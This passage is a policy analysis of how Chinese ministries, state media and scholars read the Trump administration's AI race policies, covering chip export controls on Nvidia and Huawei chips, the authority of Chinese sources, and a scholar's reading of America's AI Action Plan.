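# How Chinese Officials, State Media and Scholars Read the Trump Administration's Drive to Win the AI Race

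## Who speaks for China on AI, and which US policies they were reading

Since January 2025 the United States government has said openly that it means to win a global competition in artificial intelligence (AI) and keep its technological dominance, and it sees China as its main rival. Chinese ministries, newspapers, Communist Party journals and scholars have responded with a great deal of commentary, which varies widely in authority. Foreign press reports often present a professor's interview and a speech by Xi Jinping, China's leader, as equally the view of "China", although only the speech commits the state.

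### The American measures and China's starting position

The main American moves were these:

- January 21, 2025: President Donald Trump announced Stargate, a private plan led by OpenAI and SoftBank to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centres in the United States.
- January 23, 2025: Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made global dominance in AI a stated aim of US policy and called for an action plan.
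- April 2025 onwards: the administration first tightened and later partly loosened the export controls (rules that require a licence for a sale abroad, or forbid it) that had limited China's access to advanced chips since October 2022.
- July 23, 2025: the White House published America's AI Action Plan.
- First half of 2026: Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused Chinese firms of distillation, the training of one AI model on another's outputs.
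- September to November 2026: Trump made a run of public statements on AI, which he now called "super intelligence", in the months when the two governments agreed on a line of communication for AI incidents and met in Shenzhen.

According to ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan*, a comparison of the two countries' AI strategies, the American action plan grew out of the executive order, and the White House science office, the AI adviser David Sacks and the national security adviser led the work. The plan's aim was explicit. The words "Winning the race" appear on its cover above the title, as Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, pointed out to Hendrix (2025) in *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*.

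China had already set out its own public position in October 2023, when it launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, which favoured rule-making through the United Nations and opposed attempts to obstruct other countries' AI development. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-proposed resolution on helping countries build their capacity in AI. People's Daily Online (2026) still began its account of China's contributions with those two items in June 2026. Webster gave Hendrix an idealistic and a pragmatic explanation for China's attachment to the UN, which were that every country belongs to it and that China has a veto in the Security Council. That veto does not apply to General Assembly resolutions like the one of 2024.

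### Leaders and ministries

Analysts weigh Chinese official comment by the institutional rank of whoever issues it. The rule comes from Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) is a guide to the Chinese media based on her rule.

Xi's statements carry the most authority, followed by those of the premier, other members of the Politburo (the Party's top leadership body) and ministers. Officials vet a leader's speech before state media print it, so the printed version counts as policy. They don't vet foreign newspapers' reports of the same remarks, so those need more careful reading. Officials also draft the readouts, the summaries that each government publishes after a meeting. Differences between the Chinese and American readouts of the same talks are good evidence of what each side wanted on record.

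Publication dates can mislead, however. In 2023, Xi told new members of the Party's Central Committee that Western countries were sinking into difficulties. *Occidental Fall*, Czin and Matthias's study of how China sees American decline, points out that the Party did not publish the speech until January 2025. Readers could therefore mistake it for a reaction to Trump's return.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi usually speaks for China on foreign affairs. The Jamestown Foundation's *Rules for Thee, but Not for Me* surveys leaders' statements presenting China as a responsible power, a message that has been constant since 2017. It identifies the foreign ministry, through Wang, as the main messenger, although Xi and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang have also given important speeches on the theme.

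The ministries rank below the leaders. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) handles relations with other states, and the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) handles trade measures, including export controls. A statement in the name of the whole government outranks one in the name of a ministry, which outranks a spokesperson's formal statement. A spoken reply to a reporter ranks lowest, though much of what foreign newspapers quote comes from such replies.

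### What a spokesperson's reply can show

The MFA set up its spokesperson system in 1983 and is the only Chinese government department that briefs the press every working day, according to Xinhua's *New FM spokesperson Guo Jiakun hosts press briefing*. In *What's China's comment?*, a doctoral thesis on these briefings, Wu (2020) explains that the spokesperson announces some news and then takes questions from journalists of many countries, often on sensitive subjects. Reporters do not normally get a follow-up question and cannot dispute an answer on the spot. The spokesperson's task, Wu writes, is to defend the government's position against criticism.

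Some questions at the press conferences of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs serve mainly to let the ministry make an announcement. The transcript *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 7, 2026* (2026) opens with a question from CGTN, the state's international broadcaster, about a visit by the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons. Mao Ning answered with the dates of the visit, the ranks of the visitors and the names of three places they had seen, which suggests a prepared text. When a foreign news agency asks about a new American chip rule, however, the ministry is reacting, and its few sentences may restate a position that is years old.

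Either way, the reply is good evidence only of the position the ministry was ready to defend in public that day. A former spokesman for the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body, argued in Caixin Global (2020) that a spokesperson should voice the institution's collective opinion, not private views. He also urged institutions to let their spokespeople into important meetings, which suggests that some were not attending. So a reply at a briefing cannot show that the leadership has discussed a question, how much it cares, or what it will do next.

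Mild official language is also easy to misread. In 2012 Michael Swaine, a specialist in Chinese security policy, compared Chinese reactions to the Obama administration's "pivot" of military and diplomatic effort towards Asia. Spokespeople criticised it rarely and indirectly, while newspaper commentators and scholars accused Washington outright of containing China. Swaine thought it very likely that senior officials had been told to keep quiet because the leadership wanted no public quarrel in the year of a Party congress. The leaders may well have shared the commentators' suspicions.

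Officials have since become blunter. When Trump raised tariffs in April 2025, Wang Yi said that America's "unscrupulous suppression" of China showed a country that had lost its confidence and composure (quoted in Czin and Matthias). Any gap in tone between ministries and commentators therefore needs checking case by case.

Bell (2022), in *'Translators and traitors'*, warns that the MFA's English translations vary in quality and may convey a different message from the Chinese, sometimes by accident and perhaps sometimes on purpose. Arguments that depend on a single word should therefore rest on the Chinese text.

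### The Party press

China has an internal and a public channel of political publishing, and outsiders see mostly the public one. *Valedictory*, Miller's survey of methods for studying the Chinese leadership, describes an internal (内部, *neibu*) system of restricted journals and reports that gives officials competing views before they decide. The public media set out the Party's line after a decision and rally support for it. If ministries disagree about how to answer Washington on AI, they probably argue in the internal publications, and the public texts record the outcome.

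*Qiushi* is the Party's official journal of theory, and Czin and Matthias describe it as controlled by the Central Party School and the Central Committee. Besides Xi's speech, it has published a December 2025 article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, and another by Wang Dong, a professor at Peking University. Publication there means that the Party finds an argument worth its officials' attention, but how binding the argument is depends on the author's rank. That distinction matters for the journal's November 2026 essay on the dangers of advanced AI.

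*People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Central Committee, and its editorials speak for the committee. Articles by an unnamed "commentator of this newspaper" rank a step lower. Pieces under pen names that sound like an institution rank below those. One such name is Zhong Sheng (钟声), which can sound like "voice of China" or "voice of the centre" in Chinese. The paper's international staff appear to write these pieces. Their standing is uncertain. Swaine at first counted them as quasi-authoritative but later, as The China Project notes, demoted them to the upper end of the non-authoritative sources.

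Articles on the paper's website are a looser guide still to the Party's position. The June 2026 article in People's Daily Online, a long defence of China's AI industry, is based largely on interviews with four academics and is not an editorial. It does show what the Party's publishers wanted foreigners to read in the weeks after Xi and Trump agreed to open a government dialogue on AI.

Xinhua is the news agency of the State Council, China's cabinet. Its writers do not speak for the leadership in ordinary commentary, and they have a good deal of freedom. Czin and Matthias, for example, cite one article that likened the United States to "a cornered beast". Statements that Xinhua issues as "authorized", however, do carry official weight. Censors can also use Xinhua to control other outlets by ordering them to print only its copy. The China Project reports one such order, known only from a leak,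 from the week before Trump's first inauguration in January 2017. It required outlets to use Xinhua copy for all news of China-US relations and forbade unauthorized criticism of Trump.

*Global Times* gets far more foreign attention than its rank warrants. It is a mass-market tabloid that belongs to *People's Daily* but has to sell copies, and Miller judges that nothing it prints is meaningfully authoritative. Reporters quote it because it is fierce and responds quickly, while a ministry may take hours or days. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that such early pieces indicate domestic pressure on the government, though the government allows that pressure, and show roughly where the bounds of acceptable debate lie.

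### Scholars and state think tanks

Academics and think-tank researchers have the least formal authority, though some have close ties to the government or help write policy. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is the in-house think tank of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which former vice foreign minister Fu Ying founded, has held unofficial talks on AI and security with American experts for years. According to ChinaTalk, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, helped draft the State Council's August 2025 "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy.

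Chinese foreign-policy specialists can disagree quite freely on questions of analysis. Miller writes that they began to rebut one another in print and recommend their own policies in the 1990s, partly because catching a leader's eye is good for a career. In *Chinese Views of U.S. Decline*, Swaine (2021) found scholars divided over whether American power was declining at all, and one former vice dean of the China Foreign Affairs University argued that a weaker America would not benefit China. Czin and Matthias (2026) see a much firmer consensus that the United States is in decline, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found Chinese strategists debating the question again around America's 250th anniversary.

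Scholars have less freedom once the leadership has announced a decision, because everyone must then adhere to it in public. Editors also limit what gets published. Miller describes publishers who "play edge ball", a table-tennis term for a shot that just clips the table, by publishing close to the limit of what is allowed. They occasionally misjudge that limit and have a book banned. A scholar's article may be a personal view, a bid for influence or a trial of an idea that some official likes, and readers can seldom tell which from the text alone. Several scholars making the same unusual point within a few weeks would be stronger evidence than any one of them.

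### The recurring phrases

Chinese officials rely on fixed formulas, which the Party calls *tifa* (提法). *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025) explains that leaders settle on a phrase in private and release it through the propaganda system, and officials then repeat it word for word to show loyalty. Because the leaders claim the wording is scientifically accurate, rephrasing it changes the assessment. Miller gives the example of the "four modernizations", which for years always appeared in the order agriculture, industry, science and technology, and defence, until industry moved to the front in February 1981 without explanation. A ministry's repetition of a phrase is therefore not a sign of new anger, but a small change in the wording may be significant.

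Four expressions recur constantly in Chinese comment on American AI policy. Such stock phrases are not always *tifa*, which must clearly draw their authority from a leader or a Party institution.

| Usual English | Chinese | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hegemony | 霸权 (*bàquán*) | Domination of other states; in AI, the use of a lead to dictate terms and hold competitors down |
| Technological coercion | 技术胁迫 (*jìshù xiépò*) | The use of chips, software or other technology as leverage over another country |
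| Overstretching the concept of national security | 泛化国家安全概念 (*fànhuà guójiā ānquán gàiniàn*) | Citing security to justify measures that really serve commercial or political ends |
| AI for good and for all | 向善 (*xiàngshàn*), 普惠 (*pǔhuì*) | AI that does good and whose benefits reach poorer countries |

Chinese speakers use "hegemony" in different ways. Wang Yi uses it to describe conduct, and has applied "hegemonic bullying" to American export controls and tariffs. Commentators use it as a diagnosis, and Swaine collected examples including "hegemonic anxiety" (霸权焦虑症) and "hegemonic menopause syndrome" (霸权更年期综合症).

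"Technological coercion" is the least settled of the four. The 2023 initiative objected to "unilateral coercive measures" (单边强制措施). People's Daily Online made much the same complaint without using the word "coercive", accusing Washington of using trade and technology "as a weapon and a tool".

The title of China's 2024 AI capacity-building plan illustrates Bell's warning about translation. The English version includes "for Good and for All", but the Chinese version (人工智能能力建设普惠计划) contains only *pǔhuì*, benefit for all.

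The complaint about national security needs the most careful reading, because *ānquán* (安全) means both "security" and "safety". An established *tifa* that officials apply to AI calls for an integrated approach to development and *ānquán* (统筹发展和安全), but doesn't specify which should give way. Zhou Hui said that the drafters of the "AI+" plan agreed that "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk", where "safety" could equally be translated as "security". Li Yan of CICIR told People's Daily Online that some Americans overstretch national security to justify containing China, meaning that Washington extends the idea to ordinary commerce and research. Beijing also defines national security broadly. Xi's "holistic" doctrine, in place since 2014, covers the economy, culture, data and AI itself.

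## Chip export controls and the charge of technology denial

Throughout the dispute over AI chips, China complains that the United States stretches the concept of national security too far. Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised processors at once, and the best of these come from American designers, above all Nvidia. Washington can therefore slow Chinese developers by refusing to license sales. Beijing accuses it of doing so, which amounts to a charge of technology denial, or withholding chips, chipmaking tools, software or models from a country to slow its development. Events in 2025 and 2026 only partly fit the charge. The Trump administration twice reopened sales that US rules had blocked, and after the first reversal Chinese officials urged Chinese companies not to buy.

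### The H20 and the guidance on Huawei's chips, April and May 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after an earlier tightening of US export controls. On April 9, 2025, US officials told the company that it now needed a licence to export the chip to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast data moves between a processor and its memory) or interconnect bandwidth (how fast data moves between processors). Sun (2025), reporting on Nvidia's filing, wrote that the official reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, reported in *Nvidia set back by new US ban on H20 chip* (2025) that Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion that quarter.

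Beijing's ministries said little in public about the US rule on the H20. The foreign ministry's transcripts for April 16, 17 and 18, 2025, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference*, contain no question about the chip, and nobody raised it at MOFCOM's press conference of April 24. Much of the questioning was about the tariff war between the two countries. Meanwhile, Beijing was courting Nvidia, the American company the rule had hurt. Vice Premier He Lifeng received Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, and told him that the Chinese market had huge potential, according to RTHK's *Nvidia CEO in Beijing as US tech curbs threaten sales* (2025).

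On May 13 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, withdrew a Biden-era rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips and issued new guidance. The guidance barred anyone, American or foreign, from using or selling Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips, according to a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make the chips and had no licence to do so. It also warned that using American chips to train Chinese AI models could have consequences.

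This time the ministries responded quickly. At MOFCOM's press conference on May 15, 2025, spokeswoman He Yongqian called the announcement a typical case of "non-market, unilateral coercion" and promised "firm measures" to protect Chinese companies. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on May 16, 2025* (2025), Lin made the familiar accusation that Washington was overstretching national security and abusing export controls and "long-arm jurisdiction", the Chinese term for applying US law to people outside the United States. He also said China would defend its right to development.

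The state broadcaster CCTV asked MOFCOM about the Ascend chips, and *Global Times* asked the foreign ministry. Both questions look like prompts, so the government probably wanted its objection on record. No state outlet asked a similar question about the H20 in the April transcripts. In public at least, the ministries seem to have been less troubled by losing an American chip than by an attempt to close foreign markets to a Chinese one.

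BIS had declared that using the Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would break US rules. It then removed that phrase from its press release but kept the guidance. On May 19, MOFCOM told reporters that the new wording did not change the substance, according to CGTN (2025).

Two days later the ministry went beyond protest and warned that any organisation or individual who carried out the American measures, or helped to, would be suspected of violating China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and would bear legal responsibility. That law gives Beijing broad discretion to punish companies for obeying foreign restrictions on China, as Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025) explains. A data-centre operator in Malaysia could thus risk American penalties for buying Huawei's chips and Chinese penalties for refusing them because of the guidance.

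English versions of the threat differ. Export Compliance Daily uses "will be suspected of violating", the closest to the Chinese 涉嫌违反 (*shèxián wéifǎn*). Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* uses "may be violating", and *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips* (Wang, 2025) uses "will risk violating". All three wordings leave the ministry room to decide later whom to pursue.

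In the version of the May 21 statement that China Daily (2025) carried, the ministry also accused Washington of depriving other countries of their right to develop advanced chips and industries such as AI. This is a stronger claim than a complaint about lost imports, since a country can decline to sell its own goods without denying anyone the right to make theirs. The timing was awkward because Chinese and American negotiators had agreed in Geneva on May 10 and 11 to reduce tariffs, and He Yongqian had praised those talks as constructive at the same press conference where she condemned the guidance.

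### The return of the H20 and the summons of Nvidia

According to *Back to the Future*, a study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, Huang met Trump at the White House on July 10, and four days later Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it of licences for the H20. Asked about the news on July 15, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that the ministry generally does not comment on what companies do, and repeated that China opposed turning technology and trade into political tools and weapons. The Chinese portal NetEase reproduces his reply in *英伟达将向中国市场销售H20芯片,外交部回应* ("Nvidia to sell H20 chips to the Chinese market, foreign ministry responds").

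The Chinese-language *Global Times* was more willing to explain the reversal. Experts told Ni, in *黄仁勋在华宣布消息* ("Jensen Huang announces news in China"), that Nvidia could hardly give up such a large market and that US officials had been revising their view of China's technological strength. Ni puts Nvidia's sales in China at $17 billion in the financial year to January 2025, or 13% of its total sales.

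The two governments then disagreed about what Washington had received in return for approving the H20 chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters that the approval was part of the agreement under which China resumed shipments of rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. MOFCOM contradicted him on July 18, in a statement that Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025) translates in full. The ministry said that in early July the United States had already lifted the restrictions discussed at talks in London, and that it had then approved the H20 on its own initiative. Both accounts may be sincere, since American officials could have considered the H20 part of a deal without Beijing ever agreeing that it was.

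The American concession on an Nvidia chip did not settle the dispute over Huawei's chips. In the same statement, MOFCOM demanded that Washington drop other restrictions, and it returned to the Ascend guidance as its main example.

On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and told it to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip and submit supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into the chip or control it. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and American experts who had reportedly said that Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and Nvidia denied that there was one.

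Officials were already discouraging purchases in private. *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms over several weeks. The advice was strongest for government or national-security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. In September, MOFCOM also opened an anti-discrimination investigation into American measures on chips, and its remarks on the investigation accused Washington of containing China's development in advanced computing.

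### From the H200 to the curbs of November 2026

Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China. He wrote that he had told Xi, who "responded positively", and that the US government would take 25% of the sales. *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, a discussion by three experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the H200 a critical piece of technology in the AI race.

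Bloomberg asked the foreign ministry whether China would allow companies to buy the chips, and whether and when the two leaders had discussed the decision. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on December 9, 2025* (2025) records a two-sentence reply that answered neither question. Guo said he had noticed the reports and that China favoured mutual benefit through cooperation. He did not make the usual accusations about national security and suppression, thank Washington, or call the decision a step forward. A few days earlier, Lin Jian had also avoided answering when reporters asked whether China would buy a chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD. According to the account Fudan University published, he said he hoped the United States would act to keep supply chains stable.

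On April 22, 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives passed the MATCH Act, a bill to bring allies' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones. In its remarks on the bill, MOFCOM again complained that the United States was overstretching the concept of national security. It also said it would assess the bill's effect on China's interests, which committed it to no action before the bill became law.

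At the end of May, BIS moved to close what it saw as a gap in the rules that allowed Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries to obtain advanced chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell processors. He Yongqian responded on June 4 by accusing Washington of using national security as a pretext and destabilising the chip supply chain, according to CGTN (2026). *MOFCOM Responds on US Move to Close So-Called Chip "Regulatory Loopholes"*, a Xinhua report (Huang and Xie, 2026), puts "regulatory loopholes" (监管漏洞) in quotation marks and adds "so-called". Accepting that there was a loophole would imply that the Chinese subsidiaries should never have had the chips.

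The most far-reaching rule came on November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad to use American chips without importing them. Under the rule, data centres anywhere in the world would need a US licence to supply large amounts of computing power from such chips to companies headquartered in China, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026). BIS also required licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on to China.

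Both ministries replied the next day. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said that they went against common understandings between the two sides. MOFCOM's statement, carried in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), attributed those understandings to the two heads of state and asked Washington to return to consultation. It threatened countermeasures only if the United States insisted on going its own way. That condition let the ministry sound severe two days before a summit without obliging the government to act.

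The November replies use mostly the same language as those of May 2025, but they add an appeal to what the leaders had agreed. In May 2025 the ministries cited market rules and the rights of companies. Eighteen months later they could also accuse the United States of breaking its word to Xi. That is a more serious charge in Chinese official language, and perhaps a more useful one with a president who prized his relationship with Xi.

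### Why Beijing was wary of the chips it wanted freed

Losing access to Nvidia's chips hurts Chinese developers immediately, but regaining it may also cause problems later, because Washington can withdraw permission again. In 2025, Washington effectively banned sales of Nvidia's H20 to China and then allowed them again within about three months. Beijing could therefore object to the ban as discrimination and still not want Chinese companies to base their plans on the H20 again.

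Chinese suspicion that the sales were meant to prolong dependence rested partly on what Trump's own officials had said. Lutnick said on television in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. On July 18, MOFCOM replied to an unnamed questioner who cited US officials as saying that they did not want China to replace imports completely. In its reply, the ministry told Washington to give up its "zero-sum mentality".

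Distrust of the hardware is a weaker explanation, though some evidence supports it. The notices of summer 2025 were strictest about government and security work, as one would expect if officials feared sabotage or spying. American lawmakers had also proposed in May that exporters build location checks into advanced chips, but a proposal in Congress is weak evidence of a backdoor in a chip already on the market. Nvidia had been selling the H20 in China since 2024, and the regulator raised the alarm publicly only after Washington allowed sales to resume.

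The aim of protecting domestic chipmakers better explains why the notices also went to companies with no obvious security role. In April 2025 the Shanghai news site The Paper reported that Huawei's Ascend chips could largely replace Nvidia's H20, but that the big Chinese technology firms still preferred the H20 for running large models. Without the notices, many would apparently have bought it, and Huawei would have lost orders.

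The evidence therefore favours reading the policy as an effort to reduce dependence by finding customers for Chinese chips, combined with real security worries about the most sensitive uses. Rhodium Group also places the H20 episode in the context of China's aim to end its reliance on the United States. Chinese officials may not separate these motives at all, since *ānquán* ("security") covers both the fear that a foreign power has access to a computer and the fear that it can cut off the supply of computers.

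### The American case and the Chinese answer

The US government argues that advanced chips have both military and commercial uses and that it cannot track every chip after sale. It was concerned that the H20 could be used in a supercomputer, which can help design weapons, among other things. In November 2026 BIS (2026) said that it was applying existing protections to computing power rented remotely. The logic is sound up to a point, because a Chinese company that could train a dangerous model on a chip in Shanghai could train the same model on it in Malaysia.

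Investigators also suspected the Singapore company Megaspeed of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China in violation of US rules, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Huang had resigned from Nvidia the week before over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Renting chips was a separate issue from smuggling them, because the existing controls on physical exports did not cover remote access. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, had therefore proposed a law that would.

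Chinese officials hardly engage with the military argument. MOFCOM called the American grounds for the Ascend guidance "baseless pretexts", and Xinhua's report of Guo's reply in November 2026 does not mention Megaspeed or diversion. The officials rely instead on the charge of overstretching, and they can cite a good deal in support of it. The administration approved the H20 three months after treating it as a supercomputer risk, then approved the stronger H200 and claimed a share of the revenue. Nvidia defended the H200 decision as a "thoughtful balance", according to DW, while Democrats in Congress expressed alarm.

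The administration's declared aim of winning the AI race also makes it hard to tell whether its chip controls serve security or supremacy. A government that seeks dominance in AI has a reason to withhold chips from a competitor even when they have no foreseeable military use. The military risk can still be real, and a government can have both aims. The Chinese charge that Washington overstretches national security is therefore stronger against the administration's practice than against the principle of controlling military technology.

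In November 2026, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on chip exports to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. If so, the administration held back the restrictions for diplomatic reasons, even though Chinese spokespeople would have presented them as part of a settled plan to contain China.

### Whether the controls backfire

Chinese commentators often add that the controls will fail anyway. Exovera's *Chinese Views on BIS Licensing Requirements for NVIDIA H20 Chips* (2025), an American survey of Chinese media after the April rule, found this to be the main response. The commentators argue that when a ban removes the foreign product customers prefer, Chinese makers receive orders they would not otherwise have won. Those orders bring in money and engineering experience, and investors move into related fields such as lithography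 machines, which print circuits on silicon. In time, they expect, China will be able to do without the banned product, and the American supplier will have permanently lost its market.

The argument also covers CUDA, the software programmers use to write for Nvidia's chips. Sina Finance counted about 1.5 million Chinese developers among CUDA's 4.3 million. If they learn to write for Huawei's chips instead, Nvidia loses much of what makes its own hard to replace. CE Weekly, a magazine published under *People's Daily*, added that Chinese controls on rare earths could damage Nvidia's production.

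Some of the people making this case had a vested interest in it, and the more careful ones acknowledged a drawback. Yu Xiekang, a senior figure in the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said the restrictions would put enormous pressure on the industry's research in the short term but lead to faster independent innovation in the long run. Fewer reports stressed continued reliance on foreign chips. The Paper judged that carmakers such as NIO, XPeng and Li Auto could not abandon Nvidia immediately, and expected them to combine their own designs with purchased chips for some time.

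Supply was Huawei's weak point in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that June that the company could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. He ran the controls and so had reason to think them effective, but his estimate also weakened his case, because critics could ask why such a small producer needed a worldwide ban. In 2026 Chinese companies were still seeking American chips through subsidiaries and rented data centres. They may have done so for convenience or for CUDA, and their demand is little evidence of how fast Huawei was growing, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Chinese chips had already made the controls irrelevant.

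The performance of Chinese models gives the argument more support. The research group Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The controls of October 2022 had not stopped Chinese developers from staying close behind. But those developers did not rely on Chinese chips alone. DeepSeek, whose models shook American markets in January 2025, trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, an earlier chip made for China. A small gap can therefore reflect clever engineering and imported hardware as much as self-reliance, and nobody can observe what the gap would have been without the controls.

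The claim that export controls fail is too strong, because Chinese companies went to great trouble to get the restricted chips. It is more plausible that the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance, and Beijing's conduct in the summer of 2025 is some of the best evidence for this. When Washington allowed H20 sales to China to resume, Chinese officials behaved as if the sales would hurt domestic chipmakers, which implies that they thought the ban had been helping those companies.

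## America's AI Action Plan as Chinese scholars and state media read it

On July 23, 2025, nine days after Nvidia announced that it could sell the H20 in China again, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which called for denying advanced chips to "foreign adversaries". The plan's official page opens by claiming that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan has three "pillars". The first is meant to speed up innovation by cutting regulation and getting companies, agencies and the armed forces to use AI. The second deals with data centres, electricity and chip factories. The third calls for the government to spread American AI abroad, tighten export controls and resist Chinese influence in international bodies. The introduction, excerpted in an annotated version by the think tank CNAS (*America's AI Action Plan*, 2025), justifies the race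 on the grounds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Trump signed three executive orders at the same time, on government purchases of AI, on infrastructure and on technology exports.

The plan contains about 90 recommendations, according to DIGITIMES's *US AI Action Plan sparks criticism from China over technological rivalry*. Chinese scholars mostly tried to explain how Washington meant to win the AI race. State newspapers, when they mentioned the plan at all, contrasted it unfavorably with the one China released three days later.

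### Xiao Qian on new means to an old end

One of the most detailed Chinese accounts in English is by Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which holds the unofficial AI talks with American experts. Xiao (2025) begins *Behind America's New AI Policy* by saying that the Trump administration, like Biden's, considers AI vital to security and the economy and wants to keep America ahead. In Xiao's account, the two administrations differ over how to do it.

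Deregulation comes first in Xiao's account. The administration believes compliance costs and slow procedures hold American companies back, so it is removing federal rules and using federal money to press the states to do the same. Xiao calls this "permissionless innovation", meaning that developers don't wait for approval and regulators interfere as little as possible.

The administration also wants to build quickly. Xiao argues that American AI ambitions depend on data centres and the large amounts of electricity they need. Officials are therefore simplifying environmental rules and offering land and financial incentives. In May 2025 Trump also ordered an expansion of nuclear power meant to quadruple output within 25 years. Xiao sees the same urgency in chipmaking. Trump announced a 100% tariff on imported chips in August, and companies such as Texas Instruments had already promised to expand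 their American factories.

Xiao then turns to the use of AI. According to the plan, the main bottleneck is that large, established organisations have been slow to adopt it. The plan calls for a "try-first" culture, with regulatory sandboxes in which companies can test AI tools under relaxed rules. It would also give the armed forces a virtual proving ground for autonomous systems and priority access to commercial computing power in a major conflict, and make some military colleges centres of AI research and teaching.

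Xiao's essay denounces very little. It uses the word "coercive" once, to describe how Washington treats American states with strict AI laws. It never mentions hegemony, export controls or even China, although the plan has a section headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" and three more on controls. An American could read the essay as a fairly neutral summary of a domestic industrial policy.

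Xiao's restraint may be partly due to the venue. The essay appeared in China-US Focus, an English-language site about relations between the two countries, and Xiao, whose centre regularly meets American experts, has little to gain from insulting their government. But the essay leaves out the part of the plan that affects China most directly.

### Checking Xiao's facts

Most of Xiao's summary matches the plan's text as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, but it contains mistakes, some of which make the government look more directly in charge than it was. For example, Xiao describes Stargate as a national programme of the administration, but it was a private investment plan that Trump announced. Xiao also writes that Trump "reissued" Executive Order 14179 in January 2025, but Trump first signed the order that month.

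A more important case is Xiao's claim that the plan ties federal funds directly to how lenient a state's AI rules are. The actual recommendation is narrower. It covers AI-related discretionary funding, tells agencies to "consider" a state's regulatory climate within the limits of existing law, and comes with a promise not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive". Xiao's version is still plausible as a prediction, because the plan doesn't define prudence and an agency could use the clause to punish a state.

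Xiao also lists technology executives who joined the government, but several entries are wrong. *Trump's Plan for AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, confirms that Michael Kratsios directed the White House science office and that David Sacks was special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. But Kratsios had been a managing director of Scale AI, not its chief executive, and had already served as the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term. Xiao calls Darío Gil, who came from IBM, deputy secretary of energy, but he became an under secretary, a lower rank. Xiao also calls Sriram Krishnan an "informal" adviser, but he had a formal White House post as senior policy adviser on AI. The essay doesn't mention the plan's third author, Marco Rubio, a career politician who was secretary of state and Trump's national security adviser.

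### The "tech right" as an explanation

Errors about who held which job matter more here because Xiao explains the policy through the people who made it. Xiao defines the "tech right" as a movement of conservative Silicon Valley entrepreneurs and investors who favour markets, deregulation and libertarian social views and oppose what they call "woke culture". Sacks belonged to this group and was central to drafting the plan. Xiao concludes that Trump's AI policy reflects the movement's core principles.

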